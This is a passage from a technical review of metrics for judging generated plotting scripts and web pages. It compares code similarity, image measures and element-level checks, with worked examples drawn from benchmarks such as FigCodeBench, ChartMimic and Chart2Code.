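Some later work compares edits instead of whole programs. *CodeEditor* (Li et al., 2022) scored model-edited code against a human developer's version. NoFunEval, a benchmark of requirements such as efficiency, security and maintainability, also uses similarity to a reference edit. Kadam cites its finding that models "generally falter" on these requirements. Scoring only the edit prevents unchanged code from inflating the result. But there are usually several ways to make a slow function faster, and a good edit that differs from the developer's gets a low score.

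### Where similarity is the right question

Similarity is a better measure when the task is to reproduce a particular text. One such task is to recover the source code of a compiled program, for example to analyse malware. A recovered program that uses the original's names and structure is useful to an analyst. But different source programs can compile to the same machine code, so *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures textual and structural similarity alongside readability, compilation and behaviour. It also cites a study of Dart programs in which CodeBLEU and pass@k diverged.

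Translation between programming languages is another good fit if the target is largely fixed, as when a team keeps matching Java and C# versions of the same library. Ren and colleagues included expert human translations in their test of this task. Only 63.5% of the human translations matched the reference exactly, and their CodeBLEU score was 84.8. The best model was close to the human level, with 60.2% exact matches and a CodeBLEU score of 82.7, though both were far from 100. An evaluator who uses similarity for translation should also score some human translations to see what a good result looks like.

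Code-similarity metrics are best suited to detecting copied code, because similarity is evidence of copying. Ebrahim and Joy tested them on student-style exercises and contest programs, with copies disguised at six levels, from new comments to rewritten logic. They report the chance that a copied pair scores higher than an independent one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. After they removed comments, imports and blank space, CrystalBLEU reached 0.88, compared with 0.86 for Dolos and 0.78 for JPlag, two tools built to detect copied code.

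CrystalBLEU was almost perfect on copies with new layout or names, scoring 0.99 to 1.00. It fell to 0.83 when the copier reorganised the functions, 0.79 when they replaced loops and conditions with equivalent ones, and 0.77 when they rewrote the decision logic. Such changes preserve a program's behaviour, and Program A's loop is a mild example. The lower scores mean missed cases in plagiarism detection, and they penalise generated code for legitimate choices. Ebrahim and Joy recommend using the measures only for screening and leaving the decision to the instructor.

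Similarity can also help to detect contamination, because a patch that matches the original fix down to arbitrary names may come from memory.

### More references and simpler trees

A defender of these measures could argue that one reference is too few. BLEU's original definition allows several references, although *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) notes that studies of code summaries almost always use one. A chart benchmark could include one reference solution with a loop and another without.

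Extra references help correct programs that resemble one of them. Program B would keep its score of 0.95, because extra references can only raise a best-match score. To rank above B, every correct program needs a reference that matches it more closely than that. For a program of Program A's size, this means a reference of the same size with at most seven changed nodes. Colour, figure size, variable names, loops and the order of commands can all vary independently, so the number of references needed grows quickly. Writing enough references is feasible for a one-line answer but hardly for a full plotting script.

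Another proposal is to normalise the tree first by removing details that shouldn't matter. If we ignore all names and constants, Program A's five relabelled nodes no longer count, and its similarity rises to 1 − 8/140 = 0.943, still below B's 0.952. If the tool could also convert loops to a standard form, A would match the reference perfectly and score higher than B.

But each simplification hides some real errors. If the comparison ignores constants, a script that plots the means as 10, 21 and 15 instead of 10, 12 and 15 gets a perfect score. If it ignores names, a script that returns the wrong variable can also get a perfect score. The designer has to know in advance which differences are harmless, and that depends on the task. For example, `error = sd` would be correct if the axis label read "standard deviation".

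Training a measure on difficult examples may be more promising. When Dristi and Dwyer added some of their deceptive pairs to CodeScore's training data, its error on similar unseen pairs fell by up to 85%, while its performance on its original test data stayed about the same. They call this result exploratory. The unseen pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to mistakes that models make on their own.

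## Comparing a rendered plot with a reference image

When code draws a picture, an evaluator can ignore the code and compare the picture with a reference image. This avoids the main weakness of code similarity, which is that it can penalize code for being written differently even when the output is the same. For example, a loop and three separate commands can draw the same bars. But most image measures weight a difference by how much of the picture it changes, so they can give little weight to an error in the thin line that often shows a chart's scientific result.

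### Rendering both pictures under the same conditions

The same script can produce different pictures on two computers. A new version of a plotting library may change the default colours or margins, and if a font is missing, the system may substitute one with wider letters, which can shift the rest of the layout. These differences don't reflect the quality of the code, so the evaluator should run the reference script and the generated script in the same environment, with the same library versions, fonts, canvas size and resolution.

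For FigCodeBench, Chen and colleagues run every script in an isolated container with fixed versions of the drawing software. The prompt gives the model the figure's width and height, the packages, the dataset and the random seed. A seed makes a random-number generator repeat the same sequence, so a script that simulates its data plots the same points each time. The generated script will plot the same points as the reference only if it uses the random numbers in the same order. Two scripts that share a seed but simulate their groups in opposite orders will plot different points, so it is safer to supply the data in a file.

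If the two pictures still differ in size, the evaluator has to resize one of them. Program A draws on a 9-by-6-inch canvas, and the reference uses a 6-by-4-inch one. The proportions are equal, so the bars line up after resizing, but A's text comes out a third smaller than the reference's.

The evaluator also needs a rule for scoring scripts that produce no image. Leaving them out favours a model that fails on the hardest figures, while giving them the worst score mixes reliability with visual quality. It is best to report the share of scripts that produced an image, along with the average score both with and without the failures. A script that runs but saves an empty canvas needs a separate check, because some measures score it surprisingly well.

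### PSNR and CIEDE2000

The simplest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the pixels at each position. With x and y for the values of the same pixel in the two images,

MSE = average of (x − y)² over all pixels and colour channels

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The number 255 is the highest possible pixel value in an ordinary image file. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. If every pixel value is off by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is about 28 dB. Identical images have an infinite PSNR.

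PSNR treats colours as plain numbers, although people notice some colour changes more than others. CIEDE2000, a formula for the difference between two colours, corrects for this. A value of 0 means the colours are identical, and people can just about notice a difference of 1. Evaluators usually average the difference over all pixels.

Program B's bar chart is wrong, but it scores better on both measures. In the default layout of the plotting library Matplotlib, the bars cover about 34% of the reference picture, and Program A draws them in orange instead of blue. The extra lines and shifted caps of Program B's error bars cover only about 0.2%. Matplotlib also extends the vertical axis to fit them, which makes the bars 6% shorter and turns about 2% of the picture from blue to white.

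For program A, the mean squared difference between the two colours is 22,617. Over 34% of the picture, this gives an MSE of about 7,700 and a PSNR of 10 × log₁₀(65,025/7,700) = 9.3 dB. These are the results for three pictures, counting only the bars and ignoring text and lines:

| Picture compared with the reference | PSNR (higher is better) | Average CIEDE2000 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Program A: correct, orange bars | 9.3 dB | 17.6 |
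| Program B: wrong error bars | 22.4 dB | 0.8 |
| Empty white canvas | 10.1 dB | 13.3 |

Even the empty canvas scores better than Program A, because this blue is closer to white than to orange. If the scientist had fixed the range of the vertical axis, Program B's bars would not have moved, and its scores would have been even better.

Whether the penalty for orange is fair depends on the task. FigCodeBench tests whether models can reproduce a given figure, so a wrong colour is an error. The scientist in the example asked only for bars with standard errors, so any readable colour would do. An evaluator can remove the unfair penalty on A by specifying the colours in the prompt, but this doesn't make B's mistake count for more.

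### SSIM and the empty background

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For a window x in one image and the window y at the same position in the other,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is the variance of its brightness, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which shows whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for ordinary images, that prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical.

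Two blank windows of the same colour match perfectly, which is a problem for charts because much of a typical chart is empty. Suppose 85% of the windows are blank in both images and the rest score 0.3 on average, which is a poor match. Then

mean SSIM = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895

An empty canvas would score close to 0 in the windows with content, for a mean of about 0.85, which is only 0.045 below the poor chart's score. Averaging only the windows that contain something in at least one image is more informative, and gives the poor chart a score of 0.3. Reporting the empty canvas's score for comparison also helps.

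Many evaluations convert the images to grey before they calculate SSIM, and this removes most of the penalty for Program A's colour. In grey, the reference bars have a brightness of about 118 and A's orange bars about 173. A window inside a bar has no pattern in either picture, so only the brightness factor matters:

(2 × 118 × 173 + 6.5) / (118² + 173² + 6.5) = 0.93

Since the bars cover 34% of the picture, the colour lowers the mean by only about 0.02. The larger canvas probably lowers it at least as much, because A's letters and lines no longer match the reference after resizing. Program B loses points where its bars, axis numbers and error bars have moved. Both programs would probably score above 0.9, and small rendering details could decide which ranks first. With the canvas size fixed, A is more likely to rank first, but not because SSIM has detected the wrong standard errors.

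SSIM is also sensitive to position. If a line two pixels wide moves by three pixels, it no longer overlaps the matching line in the reference image, though a reader might not notice the shift.

### LPIPS and CLIP similarity

Two newer measures use neural networks to allow for such small shifts. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) puts both images through a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. It compares the network's internal responses at several stages and adds up the differences, using weights its designers fitted to people's judgements of distorted photographs. Identical images score 0, and less similar images score higher. LPIPS responds to changes in shape and texture, but its training doesn't cover the meaning of plot elements such as error bars.

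CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It turns each image into an embedding, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A cosine similarity of 1 between two images' CLIP embeddings means that the embeddings point in the same direction. CLIP is good at telling a bar chart from a map, but the captions it was trained on rarely mention the length of an error bar. A widely used version also shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves the lines of the reference chart's error bars about one pixel wide.

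| Measure | Better | Most sensitive to | Easily misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | higher | different colours over a large area, shifted shapes | small marks with the wrong value |
| CIEDE2000 | lower | visible colour changes over a large area | small marks with the wrong value |
| SSIM | higher | edges, text and lines that have moved | colour, if the images are grey; errors in a mostly empty picture |
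| LPIPS | lower | changes in shape and texture | exact values, the meaning of text |
| CLIP similarity | higher | a different subject or type of picture | exact values and positions |

None of these measures reads the data from a chart. That requires checks on the individual elements of the plot.

### FigCodeBench: 24 models and 6,194 figures

FigCodeBench also tests these image measures. Chen and colleagues collected figures and their code from papers, galleries and public repositories, then made variants with different colours, axes, legends or fonts so that models could not simply recall the originals. After removing scripts that failed and images with obvious faults, they had 6,194 figure-code pairs: 987 in Python, 600 in Matlab, 1,130 in R and 3,477 in LaTeX. The LaTeX figures are mostly diagrams such as flowcharts, and the others are mostly data plots and maps.

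Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Python averages of the 24 models on all four image measures in the study, with a PSNR of 13.4 dB, an SSIM of 0.65, an LPIPS of 0.40 and a CIEDE2000 difference of 13.5. The study did not include CLIP similarity. Newer models are now available, so the ranking is of less lasting interest than the relations between the measures.

Failed scripts strongly affect the averages. For GPT-5.4, the average colour difference rises from 16.6 in Python to 59.9 in Matlab. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models invent colour schemes in less common languages, even when their scripts run. But the published averages fit a simple rule in which each failed script counts as 0 for SSIM and 100 for CIEDE2000. Undoing that rule gives the averages for working scripts:

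| GPT-5.4 | Python | Matlab | R | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts that ran | 91.5% | 44.7% | 62.5% | 52.4% |
| SSIM, all scripts | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| SSIM, working scripts | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| CIEDE2000, all scripts | 16.6 | 59.9 | 44.2 | 51.0 |
| CIEDE2000, working scripts | 8.8 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 6.5 |

Among GPT-5.4's scripts that ran, the Matlab colours were almost as close to the original as the Python colours, and the LaTeX colours were closer than Python's. The apparent collapse in visual quality comes mostly from scripts that did not run. The working scripts may again have been for easier figures, but these numbers show no sign of invented colours.

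Chen and colleagues also combine the four measures into one image score. They first convert each to a scale on which higher is better, then take the geometric mean:

Q = (q_PSNR × q_SSIM × q_LPIPS × q_colour)^(1/4)

with q_PSNR = 1 − 10^(−PSNR/20) and q_LPIPS = 1 / (1 + LPIPS). SSIM stays as it is, and q_colour is based on how noticeable the colour difference is. A geometric mean makes it harder for three good scores to hide a bad one. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52. The conversion of LPIPS works against this aim, because an LPIPS between 0 and 1 becomes a score between 1 and 0.5. Even a very poor LPIPS can therefore lower the total only a little.

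The benchmark's final score, Figure–Code Fidelity, also depends on code length. If a script is longer than the reference, the benchmark divides its image score by the ratio of the two lengths, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.4 if the script is twice as long. A shorter script gets no bonus. This can change the ranking a great deal. Qwen2.5-VL-72B came first in R on this score, although the benchmark's model jury ranked its R pictures only 15th out of 24. An evaluator who wants to know how good the pictures are should report the image score and the length separately.

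### Do image scores agree with people?

FigCodeBench provides only indirect evidence of how well PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and CIEDE2000 match human opinion. Chen and colleagues compared these metrics with the jury's scores, and separately compared the jury's scores with human ratings. Twelve experts with experience in scientific graphics rated 1,000 pairs of generated and original figures, and the jury's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with their ratings.

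These two results don't combine into a human correlation for the image measures. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.79 with the jury, and the jury has one of 0.83 with people. Even if both came from the same pictures, the correlation between the measure and people could be as low as

0.79 × 0.83 − √[(1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.83²)] = 0.31

The correlation with people's judgments uses scores for individual figures, while the correlations of the image measures use the average scores of 24 models. The two kinds of correlation also did not come from the same pictures.

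The first four rows below give the published Spearman correlations with the jury, with signs reversed for metrics where lower is better. The last two rows are recalculated from the published averages with the effect of failed scripts removed, assuming a failure counts as 0 for SSIM and the jury and 1 for LPIPS.

| Correlation with the jury | Python | Matlab | R | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, all scripts | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
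| SSIM, all scripts | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| LPIPS, all scripts | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| CIEDE2000, all scripts | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SSIM, working scripts | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| LPIPS, working scripts | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

SSIM agrees much less with the jury when failed scripts are excluded, except in Matlab. A model whose scripts often fail gets a low average from both SSIM and the jury, so part of their agreement reflects which scripts ran, which can be checked without an image measure. In R, SSIM doesn't help rank the models by the quality of their working pictures. In LaTeX, all 24 models have an average SSIM between 0.76 and 0.83 for working scripts, while their jury scores range from 35 to 85. A likely reason the SSIM scores are so similar is that most diagrams have a white background.

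LPIPS agrees well with the jury's rankings, with clear exceptions. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 had the worst LPIPS of all 24 models for working Python scripts, but the jury placed it ninth.

The published coefficients also need some caution, because they don't match the correlations calculated from the published averages. For SSIM with all scripts, the calculated correlations are 0.84 to 0.92, higher than those in the table. For CIEDE2000 in Matlab, the calculated correlation is 0.85 instead of 0.53. The contrast between SSIM and LPIPS on working scripts doesn't depend on the published coefficients.

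Other work on charts points to the same weakness in SSIM. *Improved Iterative Refinement for Chart-to-Code Generation via Structured Instruction* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025) compares ways of having a model correct its own charts. On the ChartMimic benchmark, the paper's method raised GPT-4o's score for charts by Qwen2-VL, a small open model, from 2.20 to 3.86 out of 10, while average SSIM stayed at 0.60. On a second benchmark, Plot2Code, another correction method raised GPT-4o's rating of its own charts from 5.61 to 6.02, while SSIM fell from 0.68 to 0.66 and PSNR from 13.5 to 12.5 dB. The second result is weaker evidence because GPT-4o may favour its own charts.

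Xu and colleagues' method keeps a new version of a chart only if a mix of image measures, including PSNR and SSIM, improves. The gains they report on those two measures therefore come partly from this selection.

Few studies compare automatic scores directly with human ratings, and their results differ. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Vision2Code, a benchmark covering several kinds of image, where scores based on criteria written for each dataset matched human ratings markedly better than embedding similarity did. But *Figma2Code* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of web pages in which a very simple measure, the average absolute difference between pixels, correlated strongly with human preferences. The results may differ because a web page with large blocks in the wrong place looks wrong and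 has many wrong pixels, while a chart with the wrong error bars has few wrong pixels and can look perfectly good.

### Web pages that look right but do not work

Generated web pages are a useful second case because an evaluator can test both how a page looks and what it does. Zhang and colleagues' survey reports that pages with a CLIP similarity of 0.71 to 0.79 "succeed on only 0.20 to 0.52 of their interactions". The CLIP figures come from *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), but the original results differ somewhat.

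WebIGBench contains 103 pages based on real websites, each with a task such as searching for a product and sorting the results. A model receives screenshots of every step and writes a working copy of the page. A software agent then tries to carry out the task on the copy, and an evaluation program matches its steps with those on the original page. The tasks comprise 871 actions, about 8.5 per page, including clicks, typing and scrolling.

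For the six models, the agent completed between 23% and 52% of the tasks. One broken button can make a whole task fail, so the results for single actions were better, with 47% to 75% of them matched to a step on the original page. The CLIP similarity of 0.71 to 0.79 covers only the matched steps, and it fell to between 0.34 and 0.59 when Wu and colleagues included the missed ones. The survey's sentence therefore exaggerates the contrast by comparing the appearance of matched steps with the success rate of entire tasks.

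A CLIP similarity of 0.71 to 0.79 is not especially high either. When Gui and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their collection of designs, they treated two designs as duplicates only if their CLIP similarity was above 0.95.

Another result from WebIGBench is more convincing. In a second version of the test, Wu and colleagues also gave the models a written list of the user's actions. GPT-5's success rate on whole tasks rose from 31% to 60%, but the CLIP similarity of its matched steps barely changed, going from 0.71 to 0.70.

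Much of the difference lies in code that a screenshot can't show. In 45% of the failed runs that Wu and colleagues classified, the page lacked an element that the task needed, or the agent could not find the code that should respond to it. *I-WebGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of 201 interactive scientific web applications, tests this directly by performing actions in the browser and checking whether the page's structure changes. The failures it found came mainly from missing code for responding to the user, and less from faults in how the page was drawn.

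### Visual similarity and maintainable markup

Zhang and colleagues also report a finding from *Figma2Code* that the model with the highest visual fidelity wrote the least maintainable markup, the code that defines a page's structure and style. They put its share of "arbitrary" values at 37.7%. Their account again differs slightly from the original.

Gui and colleagues gave ten models 213 designs from Figma, a design program. Each design came with a picture and a file listing the position, size and style of every element. To judge maintainability, the researchers counted arbitrary values, such as a width of 123 pixels where a programmer would normally choose from a standard set of sizes. They also measured the share of elements with a descriptive type, such as `header`, instead of a general-purpose container.

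| Model | Embedding similarity (higher is better) | Pixel error (lower is better) | Arbitrary values | Descriptive elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.841 | 0.187 | 37.7% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.811 | 0.194 | 25.5% | 29.0% |
| Grok 4 | 0.800 | 0.182 | 50.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.776 | 0.191 | 23.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.618 | 0.238 | 0.9% | 35.8% |

GPT-5 had the highest embedding similarity and the second-worst markup. Grok 4 had the lowest pixel error and the worst markup by both measures. The survey's statement is therefore true of Grok 4 if visual fidelity means pixel error, but the 37.7% it cites is GPT-5's result.

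Across all ten models, the Spearman correlation between embedding similarity and the share of arbitrary values is 0.88, so models whose pages looked more like the design generally had a higher share of them. Gui and colleagues attribute this partly to models copying exact positions and sizes from the design file. In a separate test with one model, ERNIE 4.5, the share of arbitrary values was 0% when the model was given only the picture and 6.1% when it was given only the file.

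A conversion program without a language model had a pixel error of 0.12, lower than that of any of the ten models. But it copied the layout so literally that it gave 58% of the elements a fixed position, and such a page can look perfect at one screen size and broken at another. Its embedding similarity was only 0.62, so its pages score well on one image measure and poorly on the other.

The counts of arbitrary values and descriptive elements have the usual limits of static metrics. Pages full of arbitrary values are plausibly harder to maintain, but this is unproven because Gui and colleagues did not ask anyone to modify the pages.

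Image measures also can't detect hard-coded values in plotting scripts. If the scientist's script set `error = 1` instead of dividing the standard deviation by √n, it would still draw exactly the reference chart and get a perfect score on every measure in this section. But its error bars would be wrong as soon as the number of measurements changed.

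## Checking the data and elements of a plot

Program B's mistake barely affects image measures, but it is easy to find in the data behind the picture. When a script draws a chart with Matplotlib, the library builds a figure object that holds every bar, line and label, with their positions in data units. An evaluator can run the script, read the numbers from this object and compare them with the correct values.

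Reading the source code is often not enough to find the plotted values. The reference script contains `error = sd / math.sqrt(n)`, and the value 1 exists only after Python does the division. He, Dai and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Chart Specification* when they tried to extract chart data from the text of scripts, so they ran the scripts and took the exact values from the figure object.

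### Measuring the error bars

This function finds the error bars in a Matplotlib bar chart and returns how far each one extends from its mean:

```python
from matplotlib.container import BarContainer

def error_bar_lengths(ax):
    lengths = []
    for item in ax.containers:
        if isinstance(item, BarContainer) and item.errorbar:
            for lines in item.errorbar[2]:
                for (_, low), (_, high) in lines.get_segments():
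                    lengths.append((high - low) / 2)
    return lengths

lengths = error_bar_lengths(fig.axes[0])
passed = len(lengths) == 3 and all(abs(x - 1) <= 0.01 for x in lengths)
```

| | Lengths found | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (orange bars, drawn in a loop) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 ± 0.01 | pass |
| Program B (wrong error bars) | 2, 2, 2 | 1 ± 0.01 | fail |

The colour, the figure size and the loop don't affect the result, so A passes and B fails for the right reason. The test also needs to count the error bars. Without `len(lengths) == 3`, a chart with no error bars would pass, because Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty list.

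The tolerance has to be smaller than the smallest mistake that matters. Suppose a script uses NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, to calculate the standard deviation from the raw measurements. By default, NumPy divides by n instead of n − 1. With four measurements, this makes the error bars 13% too short (0.87 instead of 1), but the script would still pass with a tolerance of 0.2.

A full check would also cover the bar heights (10, 12 and 15), the group each bar belongs to and the axis label. The label matters because B's error bars would be correct if it were "standard deviation". Running the script again with a different `n` and comparing the error bars with the new expected length also catches hard-coded values such as `error = 1`.

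### When the checker cannot find an element

Correct scripts can fail this test too. A programmer might draw the bars with `ax.bar` and add the error bars with a separate call to `ax.errorbar` or as plain lines. The picture would look the same, but the function would find no error bars. Seaborn, a popular library built on Matplotlib, draws the error bars of its bar charts as plain lines.

An evaluator can extend the function to cover the common cases, but probably not every case, so it is better to record "not found" separately from "wrong" and have a person check the charts marked "not found". The prompt can also require a particular drawing command. A test that depends on a command the prompt doesn't mention has the same fault as the SWE-bench tests that reject working fixes for not using a name the task never stated.

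Other plotting libraries need their own checks. He, Dai and colleagues expect their method to work with Plotly, which keeps a similar set of objects, but only with a separate adapter. A benchmark like FigCodeBench, with figures in Python, Matlab, R and LaTeX, would need at least four adapters.

### ChartMimic's four scores

Writing expected values for every chart takes a lot of work, so large benchmarks compare the generated chart's elements with those of a reference script. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *ChartMimic*, collected 4,800 tasks in which a model sees a chart and writes code to reproduce it, in half of them with new data. A tracer records what the generated script and the reference script do as they run, and the benchmark calculates an F1 score for each of four elements:

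- **text:** the strings that the script adds to the figure
- **layout:** the arrangement of the subplots
- **type:** the plotting functions that the script calls
- **colour:** the colours of the plotted elements

The low-level score is the average of the four separate scores, and a script that fails to run gets 0. The separate scores show where a model is weak. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 90 for layout but only 67 for colour when it reproduced charts directly.

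To test the low-level score, Yang and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,200 GPT-4o charts for similarity to the original. The score's Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.77, compared with 0.70 for a score that GPT-4o gave after looking at both pictures. That is a good result for an automatic score, but the raters judged similarity, and a chart can look similar to the original while showing wrong values.

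None of the four scores covers the plotted data. Program B matches the reference on layout, type and colour, and on text except perhaps for the axis numbers, while Program A loses points for its orange bars. This omission matters most in the tasks with new data, where a script could plot invented numbers in the right style and still get a full low-level score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also don't treat details such as markers uniformly.

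### Adding a score for the data

*From Charts to Code* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chart2Code, a benchmark that tries to fill this gap. Its 2,186 tasks involve reproducing charts, editing them and drawing them from long tables. Tang, Zhao and colleagues criticise ChartMimic's tracer because it records function calls, depends on particular versions of Matplotlib and may run a script many times. Their checker runs each script once and reads the finished figure object. It gives eight scores, with data and colour each counting for 20% of the total, and grid, layout, legend, text, type and visual style for 10% each.

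For the data score, the checker pairs each element of the reference with the most similar generated element of the same type. It then compares their data values, such as a bar's position, width and height or a line's x and y values. Single numbers match if they are equal within a small tolerance. For lists, the similarity is the number of values that both lists contain divided by the number of distinct values in the two together. The score is

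F1 = 2 × (sum of similarities) / (data values in generated chart + data values in reference)

where a list counts as one data value. The published list of data values does not include the vertical strokes of error bars. It does include lines, and Matplotlib stores the small caps at the ends of error bars as lines. If the checker reads these caps, the formula gives the following result:

| | Data values | Sum of similarities | Data score |
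|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 13 | 13 | 1.00 |
| Program A (correct) | 21 | 10.3 | 0.61 |
| Program B (wrong error bars) | 13 | 11.4 | 0.88 |

The bars are identical in all three charts and contribute 9 data values each. The reference stores its caps as two lines of three points, one for the upper ends and one for the lower. Program A's loop produces six lines of one point. Only a third of the values in each reference line therefore appear in the line it is paired with, and the four unpaired lines count as extras. Program B has two lines of three points in the wrong places, which lowers its score less. If none of the charts had caps, B would get a perfect score.

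The targeted test works because it checks one quantity, regardless of how the script organises its drawing commands. A general score counts differences in organisation as data errors, so reading the figure object does not by itself solve the problem.

### Comparing chart specifications

Some charts are written as descriptions instead of scripts. In the Vega-Lite format, a specification gives the type of mark (such as a bar or a line), the data column that controls each visual property (an "encoding"), and any transformations of the data. *VegaChat* (Hostnik, Sokolov and colleagues, 2026) compares such specifications directly using its Spec Score, a weighted sum of F-scores for marks, encodings and transformations. The score ignores titles and line colours.

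For encodings, they weight recall more heavily than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

If the reference chart uses position on both axes and colour, and the generated chart leaves out colour, precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and F2 is 0.71. If the reference uses only position on both axes and the generated chart adds colour, F2 is 0.91. Leaving out an encoding therefore lowers F2 more than adding one.

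The Spec Score also gives partial credit for valid alternatives. A chart with its two axes swapped loses no credit, and one that uses circles instead of points loses half the credit for the mark. But a valid chart can still score low if it differs too much from the reference. In one example, the reference showed values as angles, as a pie chart does, and the generated chart showed the same values as positions along an axis. The Spec Score was 0.6%, while a model that compared the two pictures gave 78%. The user had asked a question without naming a chart type, so both charts were reasonable answers.

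Hostnik and colleagues had ten annotators rate 171 generated charts, with three ratings per chart. The correlation with these ratings was 0.65 for the Spec Score (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.76) and 0.71 for the picture-based score (0.60 to 0.78). The intervals overlap too much to say which score is better, and the Spec Score's correlation covers only the charts that had a Vega-Lite specification.

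Program B's mistake would be a single word in Vega-Lite, where the error-bar mark's `extent` setting can be `stderr` or `stdev`. Comparing only mark types and columns would miss it, but a test for this setting would be easy to write.

### Scoring only the unusual choices

Style scores have a different weakness, in that even a careless script gets many settings right because most charts share the library's defaults. *FigMirror* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PlotTwin-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can plot new data in the style of a reference figure. Its code channel scores only the attributes for which the reference departs from Matplotlib's defaults. A candidate gets full credit for matching the reference's value, no credit if its value is no closer than the default, and proportional credit in between.

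For example, Matplotlib's default line width is 1.5. If the reference uses 3 and the candidate uses 2.5, the candidate's width is two-thirds of the way from the default to the reference, so it scores 0.67. A candidate that leaves the width at 1.5 scores 0.

This makes the score more sensitive to the choices that shape a figure's appearance. However, it can't penalise a candidate for changing something the reference left at default, such as adding heavy grid lines to a plain chart. It doesn't score the data either, because the data are supposed to differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore give this code channel only 35% of the weight and combine it with a vision channel, in which a model lists visible defects. On the part of the benchmark adapted from existing plotting code, the three leading methods all scored above 80 in the code channel, so most of the difference between them came from the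 vision channel.

### Matching the elements of a web page

The same approach works for web pages, because a browser turns a page's code into a tree of elements with known positions. The hard part is deciding which elements correspond. Matching by tag or class name fails because programmers can build the same page from different tags, and publishing tools often replace class names with meaningless codes.

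Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *WebRenderBench*, match visible elements by their text instead. Two elements correspond if their text similarity is above 0.80, and if several candidates qualify, the closest in position and size wins. Elements without text are matched by position and size alone. For each pair, the position score is

100 × w × (1 − horizontal shift / half the window width) × (1 − vertical shift / half the window height)

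where w is a weight that is larger for more distinctive elements. In a window of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, an element that sits 96 pixels too far right and 54 too low keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its points. It gets 0 if it ends up in a different region of the page, for example on the other side of the centre line, so a small shift near the centre can cost everything. Other scores cover the alignment of groups of elements and their style.

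Text matching makes the method robust to differences in code, but it can hide wrong content. The prices "$1,200.00" and "$1,700.00" share eight of nine characters in order, a similarity of 0.89, so the two elements match. The wrong price then doesn't affect the position score. For pages that show data, an evaluator should compare the text of matched elements exactly.

### Faults that appear only in the picture

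A chart can contain all the right elements and still be unreadable. Tang and colleagues show generated charts in which the legend covers the bars or overlaps the title, or labels run into each other. Their legend score would miss some of these faults because a legend entry counts as a match if its text is correct and the legend's box overlaps the reference legend's box at all. A legend can therefore move far enough to hide data and still match.

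A script can detect some overlaps without a reference. After Matplotlib draws a figure, the script can get the bounding box of each label and test whether any two boxes intersect. This doesn't catch pale text on a pale background or a line hidden behind another, so someone still has to look at the figure.

### How well code-level scores track the picture

Chart2Code provides the most evidence on this question, because Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini compare each generated chart with the original picture. On the editing tasks, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 70.8 out of 100 on the eight rule-based scores and 33.4 on the picture comparison. (The abstract gives the 33.4 to GPT-5.2, whose result in the main table is 33.0.)

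Tang and colleagues conclude in the main text that code-level scores "correlate poorly" with visual similarity, but an appendix describes a strong positive correlation. The gap between 70.8 and 33.4 is a difference in level and doesn't show whether the scores are correlated. Part of the gap comes from the picture comparison's stricter scale, which can give 0 to a chart with several major errors. In one such case, the rule-based score was 46.

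Comparing how the two published averages rank the models is a better test. Across the 29 sets of results for the editing tasks, their Spearman correlation is 0.82. It rises to 0.95 without the five models whose scripts ran in fewer than 5% of tasks and whose averages are therefore based on very few charts. The rule-based score thus ranks models well when their abilities differ widely. But as in FigCodeBench, these are rankings of whole models, not individual programs, and the score would still put Program B ahead of Program A.

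The picture comparison is also imperfect. It usually ranked charts much as 20 student raters did, but it gave higher scores. In one published example, a bar for Microsoft stood at 218 in one chart and 212 in the other. GPT-5-mini detected the difference when it read the code and scored the data 65 out of 100, but it scored the data 95 when it compared the pictures.

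## Using language models as judges of code and plots

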